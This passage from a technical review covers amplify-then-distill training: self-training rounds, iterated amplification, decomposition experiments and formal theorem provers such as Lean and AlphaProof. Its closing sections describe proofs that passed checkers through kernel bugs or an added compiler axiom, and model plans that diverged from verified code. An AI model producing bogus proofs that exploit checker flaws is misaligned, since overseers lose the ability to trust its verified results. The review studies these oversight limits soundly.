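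A teacher model gives far more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, and the teacher gives a full set of probabilities at every token, while the reward is a single number for the whole example.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is standard in 2026 for mathematics and code, and on-policy distillation is now often used alongside it. Adhinarta and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the family's largest models partly through on-policy distillation. They also cite the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, among others, as examples of developers using it to merge several specialist models into one.

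STaR tests every trace before training on it, but on-policy distillation in its basic form trains on whatever the student writes, right or wrong, and relies on the teacher's score for each token. Any checking of results happened earlier, when the developer trained the teacher, so an overseer would need to look for it there.

Some versions of the loop use self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra help, such as a reference solution. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) needs only right-or-wrong rewards. It first trains a model to revise its own attempts, using about 6,000 examples and keeping only revisions that end correctly. A copy of that model then acts as the teacher and sees the student's attempt and whether that attempt was right. For a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, this method raised the average over eight mathematics and programming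 tests from 49.8% to 60.3%. With the same questions and a matched budget, training on the model's own correct traces reached 54.3% and GRPO reached 53.1%.

Most of the gain came from the revision training, which raised the average to 57.6% but made the outputs very long. Distillation added the rest and cut the outputs' length by about half. Replacing the teacher with the improved student then added at least three more percentage points, so this loop could also be repeated. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the teacher also writes the problems and judges which of its own data to keep. A stronger teacher should judge better, but there is no outside reference to reveal errors it makes consistently.

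### When more rounds help and when they stall

Most published loops make most of their gains in two or three rounds. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41% after the second round of ReST-EM and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped more than drawing extra samples in one round. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered test scores. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily throughout, which suggests overfitting to a small set.

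Later work shows much the same pattern:

- *Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds on medical questions with a small Qwen model. Both improved and then declined, possibly because easy examples dominated the data.
- *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports scores on MATH of 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% over four rounds, up from 55.5%.
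- *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs, where a program can check every result. Its gains also came mainly in the first two or three rounds, so a strict check does not by itself keep the loop going.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer a mathematical account. With unlimited samples, a single round would be enough, as in the example above where accuracy went straight from 20% to 100%. Real rounds are finite. If the model tries *n* questions once each and has accuracy *x*, about *xn* traces pass the check, and the error in fitting them shrinks with the square root of that number. Leaving out a small correction for sampling noise, accuracy after the round is, with high probability, at least

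F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x

The constant *k* is proportional to 1/√n, and γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. A better model gets more traces through the check, which drives the loop by providing more data for the next round of training.

With γ = 0 and *k* = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed to reach at least 63%, 75% and 77% in three successive rounds, after which the guarantee levels off at a ceiling just above 77%. If accuracy starts below about 4%, too few traces pass to guarantee any improvement. Above the ceiling, F(x) is lower than *x*, so the formula no longer rules out a loss. Four times as many questions would halve *k* and raise the ceiling to about 89%. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so a real model can do better.

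Liu and colleagues' experiments fit the general shape. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on easy problems from a set called DeepMind Mathematics:

| Model and task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2.96 | 3.56 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 38.59 | 41.47 | 43.09 | 43.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepMind Mathematics | 37.00 | 46.04 | 51.00 | 54.44 |
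| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | 97.89 | 95.67 | 96.24 | 96.69 |

The loop worked when the task was moderately difficult for the model, but failed when the task was nearly impossible or nearly solved. Results also depended on the number of questions and attempts. With 600 questions per round, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 4.1 points on GSM8K over three rounds, while with 2,400 it gained 3.2. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised the gain to 5.3. The GSM8K scores are much lower than Qwen3 models usually get, so the changes are more informative than the absolute scores.

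Moving from easy to hard questions can keep the task within the useful range of difficulty. STaR's addition model did this on its own, mastering shorter sums first. Liu and colleagues compared such schedules with a constant mixture of difficulties. A mostly staged schedule scored 17 points higher than the mixture on one kind of arithmetic problem, but a fully staged one scored almost 7 points lower on finding the nearest whole-number root. Their theory favours moderate steps in difficulty, since a large jump leaves the model with too few successes to learn from.

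The theory explains a plateau better than it explains the late declines in other experiments. It assumes that each round draws new questions, whereas ReST-EM reused the same problems every round, so overfitting could build up. Sampling new outputs often may also help explain why R1-Zero improved for so long. DeepSeek had the model write a new batch of 8,192 outputs after every 16 training steps, or about 650 batches over the run, compared with three rounds of ReST-EM on MATH.

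More rounds don't help with a question the model never gets right. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected 417 past AIME problems that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Reinforcement learning on these problems lowered the model's pass@k, the share of test problems solved at least once in *k* attempts.

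Mendes and colleagues turned instead to human solutions, which often skip steps that a model needs. A copy of the model that could see the solution wrote a fuller version in the model's own style. This resembles STaR's hint, but gives the model the whole solution rather than just the answer. As with STaR, the traces sometimes reached the known result without deriving it. The researchers therefore trained the student towards the copy that saw the full solution and away from another that saw only the intermediate results, which tended to jump from one result to the next. Across their experiments, training with fewer than 1,000 expert solutions raised pass@128 by up to 31%.

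## What happens when a person's way of splitting questions replaces the score?

Iterated amplification trains a model on questions for which nobody has a score. Expert iteration needs a game result, and self-taught reasoning needs a reference answer. Christiano and colleagues work through an example that has neither, in which a city chooses between two transit system designs. A person's quick judgement of the designs may be poor, and it takes about ten years to find out how well a design works. But a person can split the question into smaller ones, such as what each design costs, which groups it would serve badly and what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers. Iterated amplification gets its training signal from this splitting and weighing.

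### The four processes

A person, H, answers a question Q with help from the student model, X. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and H can use that answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and several copies of X. X then learns to give that system's answer from Q alone.

Four processes run in parallel:

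1. H and X answer sampled questions together, and the system stores a transcript of each subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs.

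H′ is used to save the person's time. It has to learn only how H splits questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. Its training has to continue as X improves, because X's subanswers change and H′ has to respond to them as H would.

At the start, X answers at random and can't help H. H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns those first. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones that X can answer, and X learns the harder ones too. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, describes a different start, in which the first model imitates a person and has nearly human ability before any amplification. In its example of a personal assistant, the person gives one copy of the model the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and a third the client's budget,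 then combines the results into better decisions than the person could reach alone in the same time.

The designer must train X on a set of questions broad enough to include those H will ask it as well as those that matter in themselves. H also needs a way to work with material that is too long to read. Christiano and colleagues let H look up small pieces of the material, assuming that a person can often split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it.

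### Where the goal comes from

When there is no outside score, such as the result of a game, H's way of splitting the question and combining the subanswers alone determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining subanswers usually involves value judgements as well as facts. For example, someone comparing two transit systems has to weigh shorter journeys for many people against a lost route for a few. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgements as it learns to do the task well. They add that if there were an outside measure of quality, H's method of splitting would be unnecessary, because an AI could search for the predictor that scored best.

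H therefore both improves the answers and defines what "better" means. In expert iteration, the tree search does the first job and the rules of Hex do the second. If H's method is wrong, there is no game result to reveal the mistake.

### Five tasks, with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In each, X received a set of facts, such as the connections in a network of 64 points, and answered questions about them. They used a hand-written program in place of H.

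| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *k* steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Evaluate both, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
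| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than an identical network trained on the correct answers. That network needed tens of millions of labelled examples, hundreds or thousands of times the number of calls to H. X trained on a similar number of examples or slightly more, but H′ and X produced them, so the method reduced only the expert's work.

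Producing the team's answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both H′ and X, and X then trains on it about ten times, so generating an answer takes about as much computation as training on it.

These results depend on help that might not be available for real questions. H could ask "primitive" questions, such as where a single step of the permutation leads, and always got the correct answer from the system rather than from X. H's rules for splitting were also correct. Correct facts combined by correct rules give correct answers, so the training had a source of truth even without a score. In the shortest-path task, H also checked one of X's steps by looking up whether the first point X named on a path was next to the start. If it wasn't, H returned a question mark instead of an answer.

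Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real questions. They expect H′ to need many more examples when it has to imitate a person, and perhaps to need to start from a high-quality language model.

### How errors grow with depth

The permutation task shows how one round builds on another. A permutation σ sends every number in a list to a number in the same list, and never sends two numbers to the same place. Write σ^k(x) for the place *x* reaches after *k* steps. H's rule for an even number of steps is

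σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

For example, in a list of five numbers, σ might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. To find σ⁴(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ²(5) and gets 4, which is the team's answer. X trains on σ⁴(1) = 4, without the intermediate 5. Once X can take four steps at once, H needs only two subquestions to take eight. At depth 5, X answers σ³²(x) directly, whereas applying H's rule recursively with no training in between would take 32 look-ups.

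Each distillation can also add mistakes. Suppose that X reproduces the team's answer with a 1% chance of error, independently each time. At depth 1 the team needs only look-ups, so X is right with probability 0.99. At depth 2 the team needs two correct subanswers from X, and X then has to learn the result, which gives 0.99² × 0.99 = 0.970. In general, if a_d is X's accuracy at depth *d*,

a_(d+1) = 0.99 × a_d²

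| Depth | Steps of σ | Accuracy of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.732 |

By depth 5, an answer depends on 31 acts of distillation, and 0.99³¹ is 0.732. Luck rarely helps. A permutation never sends two numbers to the same place, so a wrong halfway point always leads to a wrong end point unless a second error happens to cancel the first. (The calculation ignores this small chance.)

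The 1% error can shrink, however. Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy at each depth and found, as expected, that X was slightly less accurate than the team at the same depth, and the team slightly less accurate than X one depth down. But the team soon reached 100% accuracy on two- and three-step questions, because those need no help from X. X therefore kept getting correct targets at the lowest depth, and more training on them could reduce its errors there. The team then gets better subanswers at depth 2 and gives X better targets, and the improvement spreads to greater depths. If the error per distillation falls from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy at depth 5 rises from 0.732 to 0.999³¹, or 0.97.

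More training can't correct H's mistakes. For an odd number of steps, the rule is σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))). If H forgot the last step, the team would give σ²(x) for σ³(x). It would also give σ⁴(x) for σ⁷(x), because seven steps split into three, three and one, and each three-step answer would cover only two steps. X could learn these wrong answers perfectly and have a very low training loss.

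### The discarded decomposition

Because X trains only on questions and final answers, it doesn't have to work the way H does. Christiano and colleagues expect that it might solve a task in "a totally different way", for instance with rules of thumb that apply to the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage. People can often divide a task into easier parts, but solving them separately can be much less efficient than considering everything together, and X would be inefficient in the same way if it had to work part by part.

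In the permutation task, X's design makes it unlikely that X literally copies H's method. X processes the permutation in six layers before it receives a question, then has only three more layers to use the result. Computing σ⁶³(x) by H's rule, broken down into single steps, takes 63 consecutive look-ups. X presumably computes something about the permutation in advance that helps it answer many questions, though Christiano and colleagues did not examine what.

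The person's approval therefore covers the method that produced the training answers, not the method X ends up using. In these experiments, X at least started from random weights, so everything it knew came from correct facts and H's rules. A pretrained language model used as X would answer the first subquestions from what it had learned in pretraining, and nobody would have seen the basis for those answers. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires every round of distillation to preserve what H values, but whether that can be done is disputed.

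### Can people split real questions?

Christiano and colleagues' case only requires the team to do better than X does alone, even if it does so inefficiently. If ten copies of X working together are 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no office politics and can wait for one another to finish.

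A 10% gain is enough for one round, but the next round needs a team that outperforms the improved X. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* makes the much stronger assumption that this can continue without limit. It assumes that above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and that some people are above the threshold. Human organisations show that delegation helps, but they are weak evidence that it can keep helping indefinitely.

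The non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge a claim correctly when each person sees only one step of the argument for it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. No judge saw the whole review, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Over 49 reviews, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument also had subclaims.

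These figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results, and separately for each depth. Three other settings for the deepest arguments gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. Ought concludes that the method can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, and that the results are not enough to establish whether the deeper arguments did significantly better than the shallower ones.

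The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate, was spread too widely across the review to fit in a 200-character quotation. In other cases a subclaim left out part of what it was meant to prove, and the second expert could not point this out because a quotation cannot show that something is missing. Longer quotations and rebuttals in the expert's own words might solve some of these problems. But a paragraph can also convey a reviewer's opinion when no single sentence in it does, and splitting the paragraph loses that evidence.

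A larger test with a language model ran into a similar difficulty. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using what they describe as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote and compared summaries at every level, reading only the text the model had received at that level. Collecting the same judgements from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

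On 40 popular books from 2020, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level. Errors build up as in the permutation example, but here there are no perfectly reliable answers at the bottom to reduce them. A person who judges a summary of summaries can't notice a mistake made two levels below.

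Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Mystery novels are harder still, since a detail may become important only many chapters later. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a better way to split a book, but doubt that this would solve everything. For example, resentment might build up through many small remarks, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary.

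Wu and colleagues never took the last step of distilling the whole tree into one model that summarises a book directly. That model would have needed to read far more text at once than GPT-3 could, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation goes into summarising the original passages. Keeping the tree also let the overseer trace an odd claim in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

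### Tests with language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments test parts of iterated amplification separately. Splitting works very well when someone supplies the right split in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move should fail after about 100 moves.

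Their system gives each move to a separate call of a language model and asks repeatedly until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If a single attempt is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is only 34%. With *k* = 4, it is 99%. The actual system completed every move correctly, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough.

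Voting limits the errors that build up during amplification, while training X for longer limits those that build up during distillation. Voting has the same weakness, though, because a mistake that most copies make will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that each step is small enough for the right answer to be the most likely one. They leave open how to find good splits, and their experiment doesn't include distillation.

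*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares tasks that split well with one that doesn't. Nine models, from one with 494 million weights to a frontier model, scored identically on the parts of the tasks that split, but stronger models still did better on the task that didn't. The equal scores may partly reflect how little the models had to do, because the method makes the rule-governed part of a task correct by construction and leaves the model only the rest.

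Models can also learn to split problems themselves. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) describes a model that first writes subproblems and then uses them to solve the original problem. Training rewards a set of subproblems when it leads to correct solutions, so the method still depends on an external score. Training also had to require a minimum number of subproblems, because without that rule the model stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving problems directly. In iterated amplification, the student can't abandon the splitting because the team's split produces every target.

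*LADDER* (2025) splits problems in a looser sense. Its model turns an integral it can't solve into progressively simpler ones and trains on those. The simpler integrals are practice rather than parts of the original, so the method is closer to an easy-to-hard training schedule than to H's delegation.

Another group of systems keeps the decomposition. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model handles a very long input by calling other copies of itself. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on filtered examples of a much larger model doing this. They found that the lowest-level calls were ordinary requests that a language model could already handle, and that the main difficulty was learning to coordinate them. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, this trains H′ and leaves X unchanged. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives such a model special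 tokens for opening a subproblem and returning its answer. Each copy sees only its own subproblem and the answers returned to it. The main finding is that these models generalize to domains outside their training. They use computation for every call each time they answer, but an overseer can still read the calls.

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the other half of the scheme, distilling better answers without an outside score. The model makes several attempts at a question, and a frozen copy of the original model merges them into one reference answer. For health questions, where no program can mark an answer, the frozen copy also turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply recommends seeing a doctor. Another model judges each new attempt against these criteria. An attempt that meets four out of five earns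 a reward of 0.8.

After training, a single answer from the model was at least as good as the merged answers and took as little as a ninth of the computation per question. The test used criteria that physicians had written and that played no part in training, so the gain is not simply the model agreeing with itself. The model stopped improving once its attempts became alike, because merging similar answers adds nothing. Jayalath and colleagues show that a loop can improve answers without an answer key, at least for a while. But no person splits the questions or weighs the parts, so the model learns what counts as a good answer from the original model and a few instructions.

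A commercial project, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), makes the same substitution but keeps Christiano's name for the scheme. It presents models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" and calls this an alignment strategy that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence. A footnote defines amplification as techniques like written reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. This is much closer to self-taught reasoning than to iterated amplification. It also leaves out the person whose choices were supposed to supply the goal, so the original reason for calling the scheme an alignment strategy does not apply.

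Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) says that the company distils reasoning back into the weights to give its models better "intuition". It reports that the largest model still writes out its reasoning, but matches DeepSeek's updated R1 with traces 60% shorter. It adds that ordinary distillation from a teacher is of no use when the student doesn't see the reasoning. Christiano and colleagues' students did learn from answers alone, but on small tasks and with tens of millions of examples.

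## What changes when a proof checker verifies every step?

Amplify-then-distill loops can check reasoning steps most strictly in formal mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a language with exact rules, and a program checks every step against those rules. Much of this work uses Lean, a proof-checking language whose users have built Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics.

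### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof is a data structure called a proof term, which records the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a simple example: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One proof term for this is

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

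Lean treats a statement as a type, much as other programming languages have types for numbers and text, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A program called the kernel checks that the proof has the right type.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, which change the list of hypotheses and remaining goals while Lean builds the term. The kernel checks the finished term the same way whether a tactic came from an expert or from a language model's guess. A user can fill a gap with "sorry", which marks the proof as incomplete.

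A reader can therefore rely on an accepted proof without trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they trust the kernel and the axioms and know what the statement means. In Lean, the earlier trace that reached 408 through two cancelling errors would fail at its first line.

### Expert iteration on theorem statements

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) brought expert iteration to Lean. Proving a theorem is like a one-player game in which the position is the list of goals and each move is a tactic. But a tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so there is no fixed list of moves. There is also no opponent whose strength grows with the player's, so the researchers have to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

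Their model had 774 million weights and had already trained on human proofs from Mathlib. One round goes as follows:

1. Run a proof search on each training statement, with up to 512 expansions and eight suggested tactics in each.
2. Keep the searches that end in a complete proof.
3. Record which tactic worked for each goal, and how long the shortest proof of that goal was.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the records from every round so far, together with the human proofs.

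The proof lengths train the model to estimate how close a goal is to being proved, and the next search uses these estimates to prioritize goals. The lengths are less trustworthy than the tactics, because training labels any goal that a successful search visited but didn't prove as having an infinitely long proof, though it may be provable.

The table shows the percentage of theorems proved in a single search. miniF2F is a set of formalised competition problems.

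| Model | Mathlib, validation | miniF2F, validation | miniF2F, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 56.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 |
| Eight rounds on Mathlib | 62.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Eight rounds with extra problems | 61.7 | 33.6 | 29.6 |

On Mathlib, the gains followed a logarithmic curve. If the fit were exact, the first round would have added about 2 points and the eighth about 0.3. The loop kept improving for longer than most loops that train on ordinary written reasoning, probably because it had 25,000 statements of widely varying difficulty. Its proofs also got shorter, from an average of 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

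To study difficulty directly, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to different depths. They gave the model proofs of 100 separate easy examples, but no proofs of the 5,600. The loop proved six of the 800 problems at the greatest depth, but only after the model had trained on its own proofs of easier inequalities. Without retraining, the model proved none of the 800, however many times it searched.

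The extra problems in the table were these inequalities and 327 exercises that the researchers formalised by hand. The loop proved only 100 of the exercises. Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

### AlphaProof

To produce training problems for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many for each problem. They trained AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, first on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs, and then on its own attempts at the translated problems.

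For each attempt, the system picks a statement and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. A tree search much like AlphaZero's explores sequences of tactics until it succeeds or runs out of time. The system allows more time, up to a limit, for statements it has failed to prove or disprove before. The network then trains on the tactics in the finished proofs and disproofs, mixed with some human examples, but not on failed attempts.

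A proof often splits into several goals that must all be proved. AlphaProof scores such a position by its longest branch. If one of two goals needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the score is −7 rather than −10. If each needs five, the score is −5, so training favours splits into goals of similar difficulty. The search also prioritises the goal that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if any goal does.

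Training made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations each, a level that earlier networks couldn't reach with far more. More computation still helped, as these percentages of problems solved show (a TPU is Google's AI chip):

| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
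|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training, 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Extra training, 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. In the last two rows, AlphaProof runs the loop again for each problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and the network trains on those it can prove or disprove. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, taking two to three days for each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

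### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

A general language model can often see how to split a theorem into parts even when it can't write a full Lean proof. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, turn such plans into training data:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, works out a plan in ordinary language. It then writes the plan in Lean as a series of lemmas, with "sorry" in place of each proof.
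2. A specialised model with 7 billion weights tries to prove each lemma and may use the earlier ones as premises.
3. If it proves them all, the system joins the pieces into a complete proof of the theorem.
4. The system attaches this proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, which makes one training example.

The researchers used only problems that the small model couldn't prove whole, and collected a few hundred examples. This is close to iterated amplification, because DeepSeek-V3 splits the problem and the small model proves the parts. But Lean also checks the split, since lemmas that don't together imply the theorem can't produce a complete proof. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, by contrast, a subclaim could leave out part of what it was meant to prove.

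The student, a model with 671 billion weights, learned to write the plan as well as the proof, whereas Christiano and colleagues' X learned only final answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the student whenever Lean accepted one of its proofs. At first its proofs often did not follow its plans, so Ren and colleagues penalized it for leaving out planned lemmas, and accuracy improved, especially on complex theorems.

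The student can also write Lean code directly, without planning in ordinary language first. Ren and colleagues trained this faster mode by expert iteration. On the miniF2F test problems, it used an average of 762 tokens per attempt, compared with 6,752 with planning. With 32 attempts per problem, the fast mode solved 73.8% and the planning mode solved 82.4%. The fast mode still solved fewer problems when it used more tokens in total. With 1,024 attempts, or about 780,000 tokens per problem, it solved 76.7%, whereas 32 planned attempts took about 216,000 tokens. The fast mode still writes out the formal steps, so this is a milder change than training a model to give only answers.

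Lean checks only the code, so the plan beside it can contain mistakes. In one published example, the student model, working on a 1992 Olympiad problem, calculates that (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, when the correct value is 20. The product must be at least 72 in the case being considered, and both values are too small, so the model correctly rules out the case despite its arithmetic error. An overseer therefore can't rely on Lean's check of the code to learn how the model reasons.

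### Self-play with verified programs

A similar check works for software when someone states exactly what a program must do. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a formal specification. Verus accepts a program only with a proof that it meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas ordinary software tests try a limited number of inputs.

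One model, the proposer, writes new specifications, and a solver with 3 billion weights tries ten solutions to each. The system keeps at most one verified solution per problem and retrains the solver from its original weights. It also records how often the solver succeeded and shows the proposer examples labelled from easy to impossible, so that the proposer can target a given difficulty. This control was weak, with average success rates of 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

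Verus can reject a correct program when it fails to find a proof. Penalising rejected programs would therefore sometimes penalise correct ones, so Wilf and colleagues trained only on programs that Verus accepted.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two test sets that played no part in training:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on the original problems | 11.0 | 11.0 |
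| Self-play with verification | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without verification | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Training on new problems helped only when the loop could discard wrong solutions. Without that verification, it was no better than training on the original problems, and on HumanEval it was worse.

Repeating the loop also helped. With 1,000 new problems in total, the model solved 21.0% of the original set after one round and 42.3% after five. This fits Liu and colleagues' account of how one round feeds the next.

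### When the formal statement is wrong

In 2026, Anthropic announced a complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Nobody could check a proof of that length by reading it. But the theorem takes only one line to state: for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader can compare that line with the Lean statement and let the proof checker verify the proof.

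Many formal statements are harder to compare with the original problems. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a theorem about differences can become false or trivial if its translator forgets this. Hubert and colleagues found errors in both miniF2F and the standard set of Putnam problems. Some miniF2F statements were false, and others had hypotheses that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of such a statement is valid but worthless. Polu and colleagues' models solved two Olympiad problems, but one was a much weaker version of the original. InfoQ (2025) reports that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, raised similar concerns about examples in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper.

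Automatic translation often introduces such errors. A panel of Lean experts judged AlphaProof's translator correct on 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems, including 81% of those in algebra but only 33% of those in combinatorics. Formalisation is hard for people too. At the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the statements by hand, and their attempts at one combinatorics problem failed for the whole first day.

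Errors in translating problems into a formal language do little damage during training. If Lean accepts a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem, the network still learns from valid steps. The errors matter when someone wants an answer to the original question, and no proof checker can catch them, because the original isn't in a formal language. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) uses a language model to check whether each translation includes all the assumptions and goals of the original. For some training examples, experts had already written a correct formal version, so AlphaProof's developers could apply a stricter test. They kept a translation only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to the experts' version. This helps train a translator but can't confirm the translation of a new problem, which has no expert version to compare against.

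### When the checker is wrong

Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. It uses a text function whose logical definition in Lean gave an empty string, while its compiled code gave a non-empty one. The proof derived the theorem from that contradiction. It relied on an added axiom that trusts the compiler, so Lean's kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, and AlphaProof's final check allows only the three standard ones, so it would reject this proof.

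Lean's kernel has itself had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel accepted it because of a bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the same trick worked under comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it accepted a bogus proof that exploited another kernel bug. By September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) was reporting three more soundness fixes to the kernel, for problems that AI-driven testing had found.

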